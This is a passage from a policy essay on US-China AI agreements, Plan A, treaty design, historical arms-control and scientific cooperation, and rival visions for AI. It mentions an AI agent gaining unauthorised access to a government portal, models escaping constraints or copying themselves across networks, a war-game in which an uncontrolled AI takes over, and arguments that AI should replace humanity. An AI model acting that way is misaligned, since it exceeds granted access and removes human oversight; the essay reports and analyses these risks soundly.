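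Scher and colleagues think waiting at all would be a mistake. Nobody can reliably predict when a model will develop a dangerous ability, and once such a model exists, governments have to control everyone who runs it as well as everyone who trains one. Chips would also have spread further by then. This is a good reason to start tracking chips now, which the conditional treaty could include from the first day. It is a weaker reason to reject the treaty, because a government that won't accept a halt today might still accept a conditional one.

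### How would the limits end?

In *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, Finke (2026) surveyed agreements from the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 to the Paris Agreement and found that none specifies when its purpose will have been achieved. They mostly explain how a country can leave. Several let members withdraw because of "extraordinary events", as the United States did from the treaty on missile defences in 2002. North Korea used a similar clause to leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and many governments still don't accept that its withdrawal was valid.

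An AI agreement probably needs a better answer, since members would be giving up large benefits and would want to know for how long. One option Finke considers is a fixed term. Everyone can tell when it is over, but companies could spend the last year preparing to race. Another is to wait for a period without serious AI incidents. Somebody who wanted to keep the limits could then stage an incident, and the good behaviour of limited models would be weak evidence of how more powerful ones would behave.

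Safety tests are closer to what governments want to know, but they can be misleading too. Finke describes an experiment in which paid testers spent 3,000 hours trying to make a model produce harmful answers, and none succeeded on all ten test questions. When the researchers opened the challenge to the public, several people succeeded on all ten within five days.

Finke recommends a five-year agreement, during which a new organisation would propose conditions for loosening the limits. These conditions would need the members' approval. If members could not agree, they could extend the agreement for two years or let it end. A country could leave earlier in extraordinary circumstances with four months' notice. The fastest builders have taken about that long to complete a leading AI data centre, so members could respond if an outsider started to catch up.

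Under this plan, a member that wants to race can refuse every proposed condition and wait for the agreement to expire. The MIRI draft has the opposite weakness, because its limits last until the danger has passed, and a member that benefits from the freeze can always claim that the danger remains. The Non-Proliferation Treaty avoided some of this difficulty by starting with a 25-year term, after which a majority of members could decide how long to extend it. In 1995 they made it permanent. A trial period gives habits of compliance time to form, but 25 years is much too long for AI, and five may be too short for them to become strong.

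Leaving a treaty could also be more dangerous than never having signed one. Kokotajlo told Lawfare that ten times as much computing power might speed up AI research about threefold, and 100 times as much might speed it up tenfold. If the deal collapsed after a few years of building data centres, a race to superintelligence that would have taken a year in 2029 might take about five weeks.

Under Plan A, each country would hold a kill switch for the other's new data centres, much as rulers once exchanged hostages. As a cruder safeguard, the Americans could build theirs in Mongolia and the Chinese could build theirs in Canada, where the rival could easily seize them. If the deal broke down, both sides would lose the chips they had added since it began. In the two-player model, each side would then gain less from racing, and neither would have to trust the other.

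A forum post, *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, objects that Plan A has no procedure for settling disputes short of this destruction. In the story, a Chinese company finds a way for AI to keep learning on the job. Chinese regulators think this is fine, but American regulators want it banned, so the two presidents argue and threaten each other until Xi agrees that both countries will ban it. The post asks whether the plan is to have "a regularly scheduled Cuban Missile Crisis". One of the plan's authors replied that they had debated how much structure to include and would welcome a better idea, but that open research backed by a mutual threat would still improve on the current situation.

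A mutual threat is a poor way to create trust. The United States and the Soviet Union could already threaten each other in 1968, when the Non-Proliferation Treaty was signed. The treaty added rules, regular conferences and a much bigger job for the inspectors of the International Atomic Energy Agency, to which both countries already belonged. Plan A has plenty of inspection but very little in the way of rules or regular conferences.

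### The case against signing

Nobody involved thinks a strong agreement is likely. Scher and colleagues write that the political will does not exist. Plan A gives itself, or something like it, a 5 to 20 per cent chance of happening, according to 80,000 Hours. Kokotajlo raised his estimate from 15 to 18 per cent after the July break-ins, Lawfare's interviewer said. Friedman writes in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* that the plan's own analysis gives a 48 per cent chance that the deal would collapse or become seriously impaired within ten years. Combining 18 per cent with 48 per cent leaves roughly a 9 per cent chance of a deal that works for a decade, though the two figures may not come from the same person. Even with Plan A in place, Kokotajlo sees about a 15 per cent chance of total catastrophe.

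Friedman thinks the main obstacle is that the two governments would disagree about who gains. Plan A gives China access to American methods and time to catch up, so Beijing might accept it but Washington probably wouldn't. Beijing would probably reject a deal that protected the American lead. Inspections can't help if no division of the benefits is acceptable to both governments.

China may not think it needs a deal either. Kokotajlo believes its leaders expect their position to improve with time, and that they will change their minds when they realise they are not catching up. The forum post questions this, since China already leads in batteries, electric cars, industrial robots and much else. One of Plan A's authors conceded that China would have less reason to want a deal if it did catch up, but said the United States would then have more. So the best time for an agreement may be when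 neither government is confident of winning.

Some countries would resent an agreement that favoured those already ahead. India has long refused to join the Non-Proliferation Treaty because it lets five countries keep weapons that others must give up. The MIRI draft would put the United States and China in charge, at least initially. It would also let people keep using existing models while banning new training runs on the same scale, so companies that already had a large model could sell it without worrying about new competitors. Plan A treats latecomers better because publishing the methods would let them catch up.

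A long halt would also delay whatever good advanced AI could do, including new medicines. Plan A argues that its slowdown would hardly feel slow. In the story, AI makes economies grow so quickly that governments limit them to doubling once a year, and only 8 per cent of Americans still have paid jobs by 2036 or 2037. If those forecasts are right, people would lose little by stopping for a while at the level of human experts. If they are much too optimistic, people would lose more by waiting, but superintelligence is probably further off as well. In *Introducing Plan A*, the blogger Scott Alexander, who wrote parts of the plan, also argues against a very long delay because it would allow more time for nuclear war, pandemics and other dangers that AI might help to prevent.

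Enforcement could itself start a war. The MIRI draft allows members to "disrupt" a forbidden project if sanctions fail, and a government might see that as an attack. Israel and the United States bombed nuclear sites in Iran in June 2025, when Iran was still a member of the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Friedman adds that Plan A's vulnerable data centres could tempt each side to strike first in a crisis. The forum post points out that radar can show whether a rival has launched missiles, but the only sign of a forbidden AI project might be a disagreement among experts.

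The same post raises a concern about surveillance. Plan A would give governments physical access to the data centres that run nearly all AI, at a time when people would be using AI for almost everything. The author who replied said the plan would still work with much stronger privacy protections, and argued that a race would lead to even worse surveillance. Both claims could be right, but a government that signed the plan without those protections would have little reason to add them later.

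Finally, an agreement could make people feel safe when they aren't. Iraq belonged to the Non-Proliferation Treaty and accepted inspections throughout the 1980s while secretly working on a bomb. The National Institute for Public Policy thinks arms control, which works by counting and capping weapons, does not suit a general-purpose technology whose makers compete over chips, factories, talent and energy. Inspectors can count chips and measure energy use, but they can't determine from either whether a model is safe. Kokotajlo thinks that if Plan A failed, the most likely cause would be regulators approving a dangerous AI by mistake.

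His group has also run about ten role-playing exercises that began with the United States and China willing to try something like Plan A. These went better on average than the roughly 90 that began with a race. In one that failed, governments capped computing power without requiring open research. Both sides obeyed the treaty for the next few years, but scientists learned little about safety, and the two sides ended up no safer and no closer to agreement than when they signed. A new American administration then lifted the cap, and an AI that nobody knew how to control took over. The players invented all this, so it is evidence about what informed people find plausible, not about how governments would behave.

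Friedman would start with narrow obligations, limited inspections and concessions that either side could reverse, and would treat Plan A as a distant possibility. Scher and colleagues also suggest reaching their agreement in stages, beginning with transparency. Kokotajlo now wishes Plan A had begun with the United States regulating its own companies and then inviting China to do the same, because China would take an American proposal more seriously if Americans were already following it.

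## Can small agreements between the United States and China grow into larger ones?

The idea that one country should act first and invite its rival to follow is much older than Plan A. The American psychologist Charles Osgood turned it into a method in his 1962 book *An Alternative to War or Surrender*. He saw the arms race as a spiral in which each side's precautions frightened the other into taking more, and he thought governments could reverse it.

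### Osgood's method

Osgood called the method graduated and reciprocated initiatives in tension reduction, or GRIT. A government announces that it wants to reduce tension, then names a small concession and a date. It makes the concession on that date even if the rival has promised nothing, and invites the rival to make one of its own. The rival should be able to verify the concession for itself. If the rival reciprocates, the next concession can be larger. If it doesn't, the government makes a few more small ones, because a suspicious rival will probably think the first is a trick. The government keeps enough weapons throughout to survive a mistake, and if the rival takes advantage, it retaliates just enough to undo the gain.

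This could work in an assurance game, but in a prisoner's dilemma the rival would accept the concessions and go on racing.

President Kennedy tried something similar in June 1963. He asked Americans to rethink their attitude to the Soviet Union and announced that the United States would not test nuclear weapons in the atmosphere as long as other countries did not. Soviet newspapers printed the speech, Khrushchev said he would stop building strategic bombers, and the hotline and the partial test ban followed that summer. The sociologist Amitai Etzioni later called this "the Kennedy experiment" and thought it supported Osgood. But the first steps required little sacrifice, since both countries had just finished large series of tests and were already replacing bombers with missiles.

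In September 1991, President George H. W. Bush announced that the United States would withdraw most of its short-range nuclear weapons from ships and foreign bases, and asked Moscow to do the same. Mikhail Gorbachev responded with similar cuts eight days later. Thousands of warheads left service without a treaty or inspections, although American officials later doubted that Russia had completed its cuts. The Soviet Union was collapsing, and both leaders wanted the warheads somewhere safe.

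In 1985, Gorbachev stopped Soviet nuclear tests and invited the United States to do the same. The Reagan administration treated the offer as propaganda and kept testing, and the Soviet Union resumed its own tests after about a year and a half.

How much trust a kept promise builds depends on how likely a cheat would be to keep it too. In the two-player model, with a 20 per cent chance of disaster, restraint makes sense only if you think there is at most a 20 per cent chance that your rival will race. Suppose you start at 60 per cent, and that a rival who means to hold back always keeps its promises. If a rival who means to race would keep each promise only half the time, three kept promises bring your estimate down to

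(0.6 × 0.5³) / (0.4 + 0.6 × 0.5³) ≈ 0.16,

which is low enough. But if the promises are so easy that a racing rival would keep each one 95 per cent of the time, three of them only bring your estimate down to 56 per cent. You would need 35 to get below 20 per cent. A long series of summits can therefore build very little trust if nobody promises anything difficult.

### Rules for warships and armies

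By the late 1960s American and Soviet warships were following each other so closely that some collided. In May 1967 an American destroyer, the USS *Walker*, collided with Soviet ships two days in a row in the Sea of Japan. A year later a Soviet bomber crashed after flying low past an American aircraft carrier.

In May 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union signed the Incidents at Sea Agreement. It banned mock attacks in which ships aimed guns or missiles at the other side's ships, and it required agreed signals and three to five days' notice of dangerous exercises. Naval attachés passed on complaints, and officers from the two navies met every year to review incidents. Dangerous encounters became less common, and the navies kept talking through the early 1980s, when their governments barely spoke to each other. But the agreement did not limit the size of either surface fleet or where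 it could sail, and it never led to an agreement that set such limits.

Another set of confidence-building measures did grow. In the Helsinki Final Act of 1975, the United States, Canada, the Soviet Union and nearly all of Europe agreed to give 21 days' notice of military exercises involving more than 25,000 troops. In 1986 they lowered the threshold to 13,000 troops, doubled the notice to 42 days and gave each other the right to inspect exercises on the ground, which the Soviet Union had long regarded as spying. In 1990, NATO and the Soviet bloc agreed to verified limits on their tanks, artillery and aircraft in Europe.

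People hope for this kind of growth with AI. It took 15 years, though, and the large steps came after Gorbachev took power. The earlier measures gave him rules to build on, but there is little sign they would have grown so much under his predecessors.

### The American and Chinese record

The two governments' own summaries of their meetings, called readouts, show how much they agreed on each time.

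| Meeting | American account | Chinese account |
|---|---|---|
| Geneva, May 2024 | Raised China's misuse of AI | Objected to American restrictions on Chinese AI |
| Lima, November 2024 | Humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons | The same |
| Washington, September 2026 | A "super intelligence" dialogue, meeting next *by* November, and an incident channel | An AI dialogue, meeting next *in* November, and an incident channel |
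| Shenzhen, November 2026 | "Minimum guardrails", and humans involved in major military decisions | More coordination on safety, and AI under human control |

Presidents Biden and Xi had agreed to the Geneva talks at a summit in California the previous November. The American team came from the White House and the State Department, and a Foreign Ministry official led the Chinese team. The two sides issued no joint statement and held no second round before Biden left office.

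The Lima statement was a small change in China's position. The United States, Britain and France had made the same commitment about nuclear weapons in 2022 and urged China and Russia to join them, but China had not done so. This time the American and Chinese governments both published the commitment.

The new administration restarted the process at a summit in Beijing in May 2026. According to a commentary from Fudan University in Shanghai (2026), the summit put AI into "a more pragmatic framework" for talks. China's Commerce Ministry said the two countries first discussed AI under this arrangement in September, during trade negotiations (quoted in Global Times, *China, US hold first dialogue on AI*, 2026).

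The September summit in Washington produced more than Trump had led people to expect. On the morning of 24 September, Political Wire's *Trump Says No Moves Toward U.S.-China AI Guardrails* (2026) quoted him as saying that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that China did too. By the end of the visit, the two governments had agreed on the dialogue and the incident channel. They also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). Analysts quoted there saw no major breakthrough but thought the new working groups could keep disputes from escalating.

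In New York on 10 November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described a more ambitious dialogue than the exchange of views on risks and benefits promised in the September texts. He expected the two sides to share their methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping "human judgment firmly in command", according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He also said nobody should have illusions about how far the two countries' interests differed.

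Nine days later Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen. Trump told NBC that they thought it was good to have "at least minimum guardrails" but "didn't get into the definition", according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). The next day Bessent added the understanding on military decisions. Neither point appears in Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), which reports that Xi called for the two countries to coordinate against AI's safety risks and make sure that AI "always remains under human control".

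Beijing has not made the narrower promise in its own words. If a Chinese general later let an AI launch a major operation, Washington would have only Bessent's word that this broke an agreement. The omission doesn't prove that Bessent was wrong, because Xi's phrase is broad enough to cover military decisions and Chinese readouts are often brief.

It is unclear whether the dialogue met in November. Bessent had said that the Shenzhen summit would "advance" the dialogue, which could mean a formal session or just a conversation between the presidents. Xinhua's account mentions an agreement to draw up an action plan for the whole relationship, but no session on AI. The difference between "by" and "in" November may be unintentional, but it makes it slightly easier for Washington to say that it kept to the timetable.

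### What would the incident channel do?

The two governments have published no binding treaty on AI with penalties. The Lima statement and the Shenzhen understanding are political promises, which a later president could drop without anyone's approval. The September texts mainly commit the two sides to talking.

The channel is the most practical item, but the governments have left out most of what would make it work. They have not defined an incident or, as Berkowitz points out, explained what each side would tell the other. They also have not publicly named the offices that will answer calls, set a time limit for replying, or announced that the channel is open. In his November speech, Bessent still described it as something they had agreed to establish.

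Before the summit, American officials had proposed alerts for AI incidents that threaten national security, Stan reports. That standard would leave a lot to each government's judgement. In June 2026 an OpenAI agent gained unauthorised access to an Australian government portal, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). Neither American nor Chinese security was obviously at stake, so Washington could reasonably have sent no alert. But Chinese officials might have wanted to know about the breach, since an American agent could break into their systems too.

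Sending an alert can also embarrass a country or help its rival. A country that reports an escaped model admits that one of its companies lost control of it, and perhaps reveals what the model can do. If criminals attacked American hospitals with a Chinese model that anyone can download, a call from Washington to Beijing would sound like an accusation.

American officials have struggled to reach their Chinese counterparts in past emergencies. After a Chinese fighter collided with an American spy plane in April 2001, the US ambassador in Beijing spent hours trying to reach Chinese officials. In February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from the American defence secretary. Officials in Beijing may be unwilling to speak until the leadership has decided what to say. So an AI channel will need people at both ends who are allowed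 to answer at once, especially if an AI agent is copying itself from one network to another.

The navies' 1972 agreement was much more specific. It listed what captains must not do, named the people who would handle complaints, and set a yearly meeting. But by then their ships had been colliding for years, and the navies knew exactly which behaviour they wanted to stop. The incident channel could begin with a short list of equally concrete cases, such as an AI agent that gets into the other country's power grid or military network.

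### Chip controls and "minimum guardrails"

On 16 November, three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department moved to tighten China's access to advanced AI chips. The measures covered chips in overseas data centres where Chinese customers can rent computing power, AsiaOne reported. The summit did not settle the dispute. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) describes the leaders holding hands and hugging briefly despite serious disagreements over chips. Analysts quoted in CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) thought the new controls would test how much strain the improved relationship could take.

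Osgood wanted a rival to be able to read a government's intentions from a series of friendly actions. In November, Chinese officials saw a friendly summit and a hostile regulation in the same week. They could easily conclude that the regulation showed what Washington really wanted.

Supporters of the controls can reasonably point out that Osgood never asked a government to give up the strength that protects it, and that a country with a secure lead can survive being cheated. American officials might be more willing to hold back on AI if they knew China could not overtake them. But Chinese officials would have less reason to trust an agreement that left them permanently behind.

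Washington has also made concessions on chips without getting much in return, and concessions that China doesn't want cannot build much trust. Washington licensed the sale of Nvidia's H200, but Bessent says China has ordered few because it is trying to develop its own chips.

Trump's position is unclear. In September he dismissed fears of human extinction from AI as a "sick conspiracy" to help China, and was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve America's lead. In Shenzhen he favoured minimum guardrails, but on the same day he said of strong regulations to control AI, "Frankly, I won't allow that." Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) and EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) both describe Trump and Xi as taking different approaches.

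Trump's statements may be consistent if, like his science adviser Michael Kratsios, he objects mainly to rules made by international bodies. A short list of things that neither Washington nor Beijing will do would not require a global regulator. The obstacle would then be how little the list covered. If "minimum" means keeping humans in charge of weapons that both armies already want to control, the list will not affect the race to AGI.

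### What does China want?

Chinese leaders have said for years that AI should stay under human control, that the United Nations should have the main role in governing it, and that poorer countries should share in its benefits. They also object to American chip controls. These positions suit a country that is behind in the most advanced AI and wants support from the rest of the world, so they are weak evidence of how dangerous Chinese leaders think superintelligence would be.

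In November 2026, *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's main theory journal, published a more explicit essay, *What practical challenges does global AI governance face?* It warned that the most advanced models already showed signs of escaping human constraints and that an intelligence explosion could threaten human survival. According to the LessWrong post *Trump on superintelligence* (2026), Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, called this the strongest language on existential risk to appear in such an authoritative outlet.

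Prominent Chinese scientists had already given similar warnings at international meetings, but this one was published by *Qiushi*, which exists to explain the party's thinking to its own officials. Officials who read the essay learn that it is safe to take the danger seriously. Only two months earlier, a Foreign Ministry spokesman had responded to Dario Amodei's call to slow down by criticising "fear-mongering".

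The essay does not show that China has decided to slow down, because it could be meant to prepare officials for stricter rules at home or to support China's wish to lead international bodies on AI. The party could also sincerely fear superintelligence and conclude that China must not let America control it. Chinese leaders could show what they meant by making a serious concession, such as letting foreigners test the country's best models before release.

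The essay still helps people in Washington who want an agreement. Bessent argues against a pause on the grounds that China would never join one, which is harder to maintain now that the party's own journal has published a warning about human survival. But an American official who suspects a trick can dismiss the essay as easily as the Reagan administration dismissed Gorbachev's offer in 1985.

### Other diplomatic tracks

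In July 2025, China proposed a World AI Cooperation Organisation, perhaps based in Shanghai. Premier Li Qiang presented it as a way to coordinate rules and prevent AI from becoming "an exclusive game" for a few countries and companies. It could give developing countries a say, but the United States is unlikely to join an organisation that its rival founded and hosts.

The UN set up a Global Dialogue on AI Governance and its scientific panel in August 2025. Governments, companies and campaigners planned to meet for the dialogue in Geneva in July 2026 and in New York in 2027. Neither the dialogue nor the panel covers military AI or can impose rules. The UN Security Council can impose rules, but any of its five permanent members can veto them. ABC News' *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026) reports that the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Hugging Face briefed the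 council on AI's risks in September 2026.

More than 200 prominent people, including ten Nobel laureates, sought a firmer agreement through the Global Call for AI Red Lines, launched at the UN in September 2025. They asked governments to agree by the end of 2026 on things that AI must never do or that people must never use it for. One example was giving AI command of nuclear weapons, which the United States and China had already agreed in Lima to rule out. With less than a month left before the deadline, governments have not agreed on a wider list.

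These tracks include far more countries than the talks between the United States and China, but have less influence over the companies that build the most capable models. They could help by working out definitions that Washington and Beijing later borrow, as the International Atomic Energy Agency's guidelines helped after Chernobyl.

### Do talks lead anywhere?

People who favour small steps think that officials who meet regularly learn whom to call, what worries the other side and which promises it keeps. The American and Soviet navies are good evidence for this, because they kept meeting when relations were bad. The evidence from the United States and China is weaker, because Chinese leaders have repeatedly called off talks to show displeasure. China cancelled several sets of military talks in August 2022 after Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the House, visited Taiwan. In July 2024 it suspended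 talks on nuclear arms control over American weapons sales to the island.

Xi raised Taiwan again in Shenzhen, calling on the American side to "avoid major disruptions" to the relationship. The AI dialogue's ties to trade are another weakness. It began within trade negotiations, and Bessent, who leads it for the Americans, also handles tariffs. The tariff truce expires in January 2027. The connection to trade gives AI regular attention from powerful officials, but a dispute over a product such as soybeans could interrupt talks about losing control of AI models.

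Some critics worry that governments hold talks instead of setting limits. A president under pressure to act can point to a dialogue and do nothing else, and the September agreement came after weeks of public demands for tougher rules. The partial test ban similarly reduced pressure for a complete one. Between the two governments, this worry seems overstated for now, because neither was offering a limit that the talks could have replaced. It is more serious within the United States, where Congress is considering restrictions and the White House could argue that they would interfere with diplomacy.

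Others fear that talks will help China to catch up. American experts who explain how they test a model may reveal what the model can do, and a test for dangerous abilities can show a developer how to bring them out. But governments have managed this kind of risk before. In the 1960s American officials deliberately let the Soviet Union learn about the electronic locks that prevent unauthorised use of nuclear weapons, because an accidental Soviet launch would have killed Americans too. The United States and China could share ways to stop a model escaping from a test environment, and keep secret their tests of whether a model can design viruses.

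Sarah Kreps, who expects AGI to eventually help keep the peace, told ABC News that both countries want to avoid a catastrophe but also value AI for competition, which makes it "very difficult to take aggressive action together". Other analysts in the article thought modest steps could still lead to closer diplomacy. Both views fit the record so far. In two and a half years, the two governments have gone from complaining to each other in Geneva to agreeing on a way to report accidents, but neither has given up anything it wanted to build.

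The presidents expect to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami. The United States has already asked the G20 not to govern AI, so a broad agreement there is very unlikely. But the two governments could still each name an office to handle the incident channel, publish a few examples of what would trigger a call, and hold a practice alert. These steps would not slow down either country's AI, so failing to take them would suggest that the governments agreed to the channel mainly to have something to announce.

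## Can a shared picture of the future unite rivals?

Washington and Beijing have so far agreed mainly on what they want to prevent. Rivals have also worked together on goals they shared, and a shared hope might make an AI race less dangerous. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, a race is safer when competitors mind each other's success less, and two governments that wanted the same future would have less reason to care which of them reached it first.

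### Smallpox

In May 1958 Viktor Zhdanov, the Soviet deputy health minister, asked the World Health Assembly in Minneapolis to wipe out smallpox, which was killing about two million people a year. He quoted Thomas Jefferson as a nod to the host country and offered 25 million doses of heat-resistant vaccine a year. The Soviet Union had eliminated the disease at home by 1936, but travellers kept bringing it back.

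The United States showed little interest at first. Erez Manela's *A Pox on Your Narrative* explains that Washington was backing a campaign against malaria and saw the Soviet proposal as a bid for influence. By 1965 the malaria campaign was failing and the Vietnam War was damaging America's reputation, so President Lyndon Johnson backed smallpox eradication. In 1966 the assembly debated a ten-year plan for three days and passed it by two votes, according to *Lessons from the eradication of smallpox* (Henderson and Klepac, 2013).

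Donald Henderson, an American, ran the smallpox eradication programme. Soviet officials objected to having an American in charge, then told him they had checked him out and would support him. The Soviet Union gave 1.4 billion doses of vaccine between 1958 and 1979, and the United States provided money and more than 100 technical staff. The last natural case occurred in Somalia in October 1977.

*Smallpox Eradication*, from the American think tank CSIS, argues that the American and Soviet governments acted largely out of self-interest. The United States was spending $15 million to $20 million a year to protect itself from smallpox, and its share of the global campaign came to $32 million, so success would pay for itself in about two years. Neither country had anything to fear from the other vaccinating more people, so the campaign needed little trust between governments. It did build trust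 among the people doing the work. When some of the Soviet vaccine proved ineffective, Henderson settled the matter quietly with his Soviet counterparts.

That trust did not extend to weapons. In 1971 ten people in the Soviet city of Aralsk caught smallpox and three died. *Release of a Secret Soviet Smallpox Report* (Tucker and Zilinskas, 2002) describes an analysis suggesting that the virus came from an open-air weapons test on an island in the Aral Sea. If so, the Soviet Union was testing smallpox as a weapon while giving away the vaccine. Eradication would have made such a weapon more dangerous, because countries stopped vaccinating once the disease was gone.

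### Atoms for Peace

In December 1953 President Dwight Eisenhower proposed that the nuclear powers give some of their uranium and other bomb material to an international agency, which would distribute it for peaceful uses. The plan was supposed to create trust and draw Moscow into arms control talks, according to the Arms Control Association's *The Enduring Effects of Atoms for Peace*.

Moscow was sceptical but joined the negotiations. It hoped for influence and scientific contacts, and did not want the United States to dominate civilian nuclear power, the historian David Holloway explains in *The Soviet Union and the Creation of the International Atomic Energy Agency*. Twelve countries, including both superpowers, presented a draft statute in October 1956, and the agency was established the following July, according to the IAEA. A Wilson Center summary of Elisabeth Röhrlich's research describes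 the superpowers' understanding in these talks as "at times strikingly good". A new conflict was emerging between countries with nuclear technology and those without it.

This project built a working relationship where there had been very little trust. But it did not slow the arms race, and the American stockpile grew from 1,005 nuclear weapons to more than 20,000 while Eisenhower was president. Röhrlich argues that the agency's promotion of nuclear energy helped it succeed, because scientists from hostile countries could keep working together in a crisis. A contributor to RJISSF's *Roundtable 15 24*, a set of reviews, was reading Röhrlich's book around the time Russian troops seized the Zaporizhzhia nuclear plant in March 2022, and wondered whether the argument still held.

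Atoms for Peace also helped countries build bombs. The United States sold India ten tons of heavy water for a research reactor in 1955 and had provided more than $93 million in loans and grants by 1974, the year India tested a nuclear device. In September 1955 Isidor Rabi, who chaired the Atomic Energy Commission's advisory committee, warned a State Department adviser that without effective international controls even India would go into "the weapons business".

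The political scientist Matthew Fuhrmann studied more than 2,000 civilian nuclear agreements in *Spreading Temptation* (2009). Countries that received civilian nuclear help were more likely to start a weapons programme and to succeed in building a bomb, especially if they also faced a military threat. Some may have asked for help because they already wanted a bomb. The Arms Control Association credits Atoms for Peace with creating the inspection system that later helped stop diversions in Argentina, Brazil, Taiwan and South Korea.

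### Fusion and the Space Station

ITER, an experimental fusion reactor in southern France, began at the Geneva summit of November 1985, where Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev called for cooperation on fusion in the last item of a long joint statement. ITER's *40 years ago in Geneva* notes that the statement also listed more television coverage of sport. William Martin, who worked for Reagan, later called fusion "the only tangible product agreed upon" at the summit, quoted in ITER's *Conceived in Geneva, born in Reykjavik, baptized in Vienna*.

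The scientists already trusted one another by 1985. In ITER's *Michael Roberts*, an American fusion official recalls decades of personal contact before then. From 1978, hundreds of researchers from the Soviet Union, the United States, Europe and Japan met in Vienna several times a year to discuss a joint reactor called INTOR. The project made little progress, which Energy Encyclopedia's *ITER organisation* attributes to the lack of a strong political need for something so expensive. The 1985 summit created that need because both leaders wanted to show that relations were improving.

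ITER has been durable but very slow. China joined in 2003, and Euronews' *Europe has cut ties with Russia* (2026) reports that Russia still has a role despite European sanctions. By July 2026 workers had installed six of the nine sections of the reactor's core, almost six months ahead of schedule, according to World Nuclear News' *In pictures* (2026). But the schedule has slipped so often that the project does not expect to run on its full fuel mixture until 2039, 54 years after the 1985 Geneva summit. The members could tolerate the delays because none feared that another would use fusion to dominate the rest.

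American and Soviet crews docked in orbit in 1975, but the International Space Station became possible only after the Soviet Union collapsed. The Clinton administration invited Russia to join in 1993, partly to keep Russian rocket engineers from selling their skills to countries that wanted missiles. The station's first section went into orbit in 1998.

Russia's invasion of Ukraine in 2022 destroyed most of the remaining goodwill between Russia and the United States, but their crews went on living together on the International Space Station. The station relied on Russian engines to stay in orbit and on American solar panels for much of its power, so neither country could easily leave. China was never a member. In 2011 the US Congress barred NASA from working with China without special approval, and China built its own station. If a joint AGI project left China out, China could likewise build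 its own AGI.

### Five pictures of where intelligence should go

Everyone who worked on smallpox knew what success would look like. People who write about advanced AI want very different things from it.

The physicist Anthony Aguirre, a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, wants AI to remain a tool. In the 2025 essay *Keep the Future Human*, he argues that the danger comes from combining high intelligence, generality and autonomy in one system. He would accept a program that excels at designing drugs but can do little else, or a capable general assistant that cannot act by itself. He wants governments to stop companies from building systems with all three.

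Scott Alexander hopes countries will delay superintelligence and build it together, as in Plan A. In *Introducing Plan A*, he imagines people around 2040 giving trusted AIs the final say over matters such as nuclear weapons, while human leaders still run day-to-day policy. If those AIs thought superintelligence would not be safe until 2100, he would wait. Well before then, the story has a citizen's dividend rising from $25,000 a person in 2033 to $1.6 million in 2035.

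The investor Marc Andreessen wants AI as fast as possible. In *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (2023), he wrote that slowing it down would lead to deaths, and he called deaths that AI could have prevented "a form of murder". Dario Amodei's 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace* described similar benefits. He thought AI could fit 50 to 100 years of progress in biology and medicine into 5 to 10. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum count Amodei and Sam Altman among those who argued that democracies had to reach AGI before authoritarian states. Two years after his essay, Amodei was asking companies to slow down. His view of the danger had changed, and he could ask for this without giving up any of his hopes for medicine.

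Some people would be content for machines to replace us. In a 2023 talk called *AI Succession*, the computer scientist Richard Sutton, who later won the Turing Award, argued that humanity should prepare for AI to take over and not resist it. The writer Daniel Faggella popularised the phrase "worthy successor" for a mind so capable and morally valuable that people would gladly let it decide the future. He doubts that a race to build AGI would produce one, so he supports international coordination.

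Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor consider talk of superintelligence misleading. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they compare AI to electricity and the internet and call it "a tool that we can and should remain in control of". They think drastic restrictions would concentrate power in a few companies and leave society less able to cope with accidents.

These writers' positions on three practical questions are roughly as follows. Some of the answers are inferences from their general views.

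| Picture | Report dangerous incidents? | Stop work on superintelligence for now? | Keep humans in charge for good? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI as a tool | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Superintelligence later and jointly | Yes | Yes | Only in part |
| Fast development | Perhaps, if it costs little | No | Usually |
| Worthy successors | Probably | Divided | No |
| A technology like others | Yes | No | Yes |

Aguirre and Alexander could sign the same halt even though only one of them hopes it will end. Aguirre, Narayanan and Kapoor all want humans to stay in charge, but they disagree about a halt because they disagree about what AI is likely to become.

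The differences in the final column are much harder to negotiate. Sutton and Aguirre could both accept a delay, but no treaty could give them both what they ultimately want. A handover of power to machines would probably be irreversible, so its opponents would have to win every time it was debated.

### Agreeing without the same reasons

In *Political Liberalism* (1993), the philosopher John Rawls argued that people with incompatible religions and philosophies could live under the same rules if they reached an overlapping consensus, in which each group supports the rules for moral reasons that it finds in its own beliefs. Rawls distinguished this from a modus vivendi, a truce that each side keeps only while it is too weak to win. Catholics and Protestants in sixteenth-century Europe often tolerated each other on those terms. An overlapping consensus should survive the changes in the balance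 of power that break a truce.

American and Chinese promises on AI look more like a truce, because either government might well reconsider any limit it had accepted if it gained a secure lead. Rawls was also writing about citizens of a democracy, who share courts and a constitution, and two rival states have much less in common.

In a 1995 article, *Incompletely Theorized Agreements*, the legal scholar Cass Sunstein pointed out that people often accept a particular decision without agreeing on the theory behind it. One person may want to protect a rare plant because species have a right to exist, and another because it might contain a useful drug. Rawls looked for agreement on general principles, but Sunstein thought people who disagree about principles can often agree on a specific case. The French philosopher Jacques Maritain reported a similar experience in the 1940s among people working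 on a declaration of human rights. One of them said they agreed about the rights on condition that nobody asked them why.

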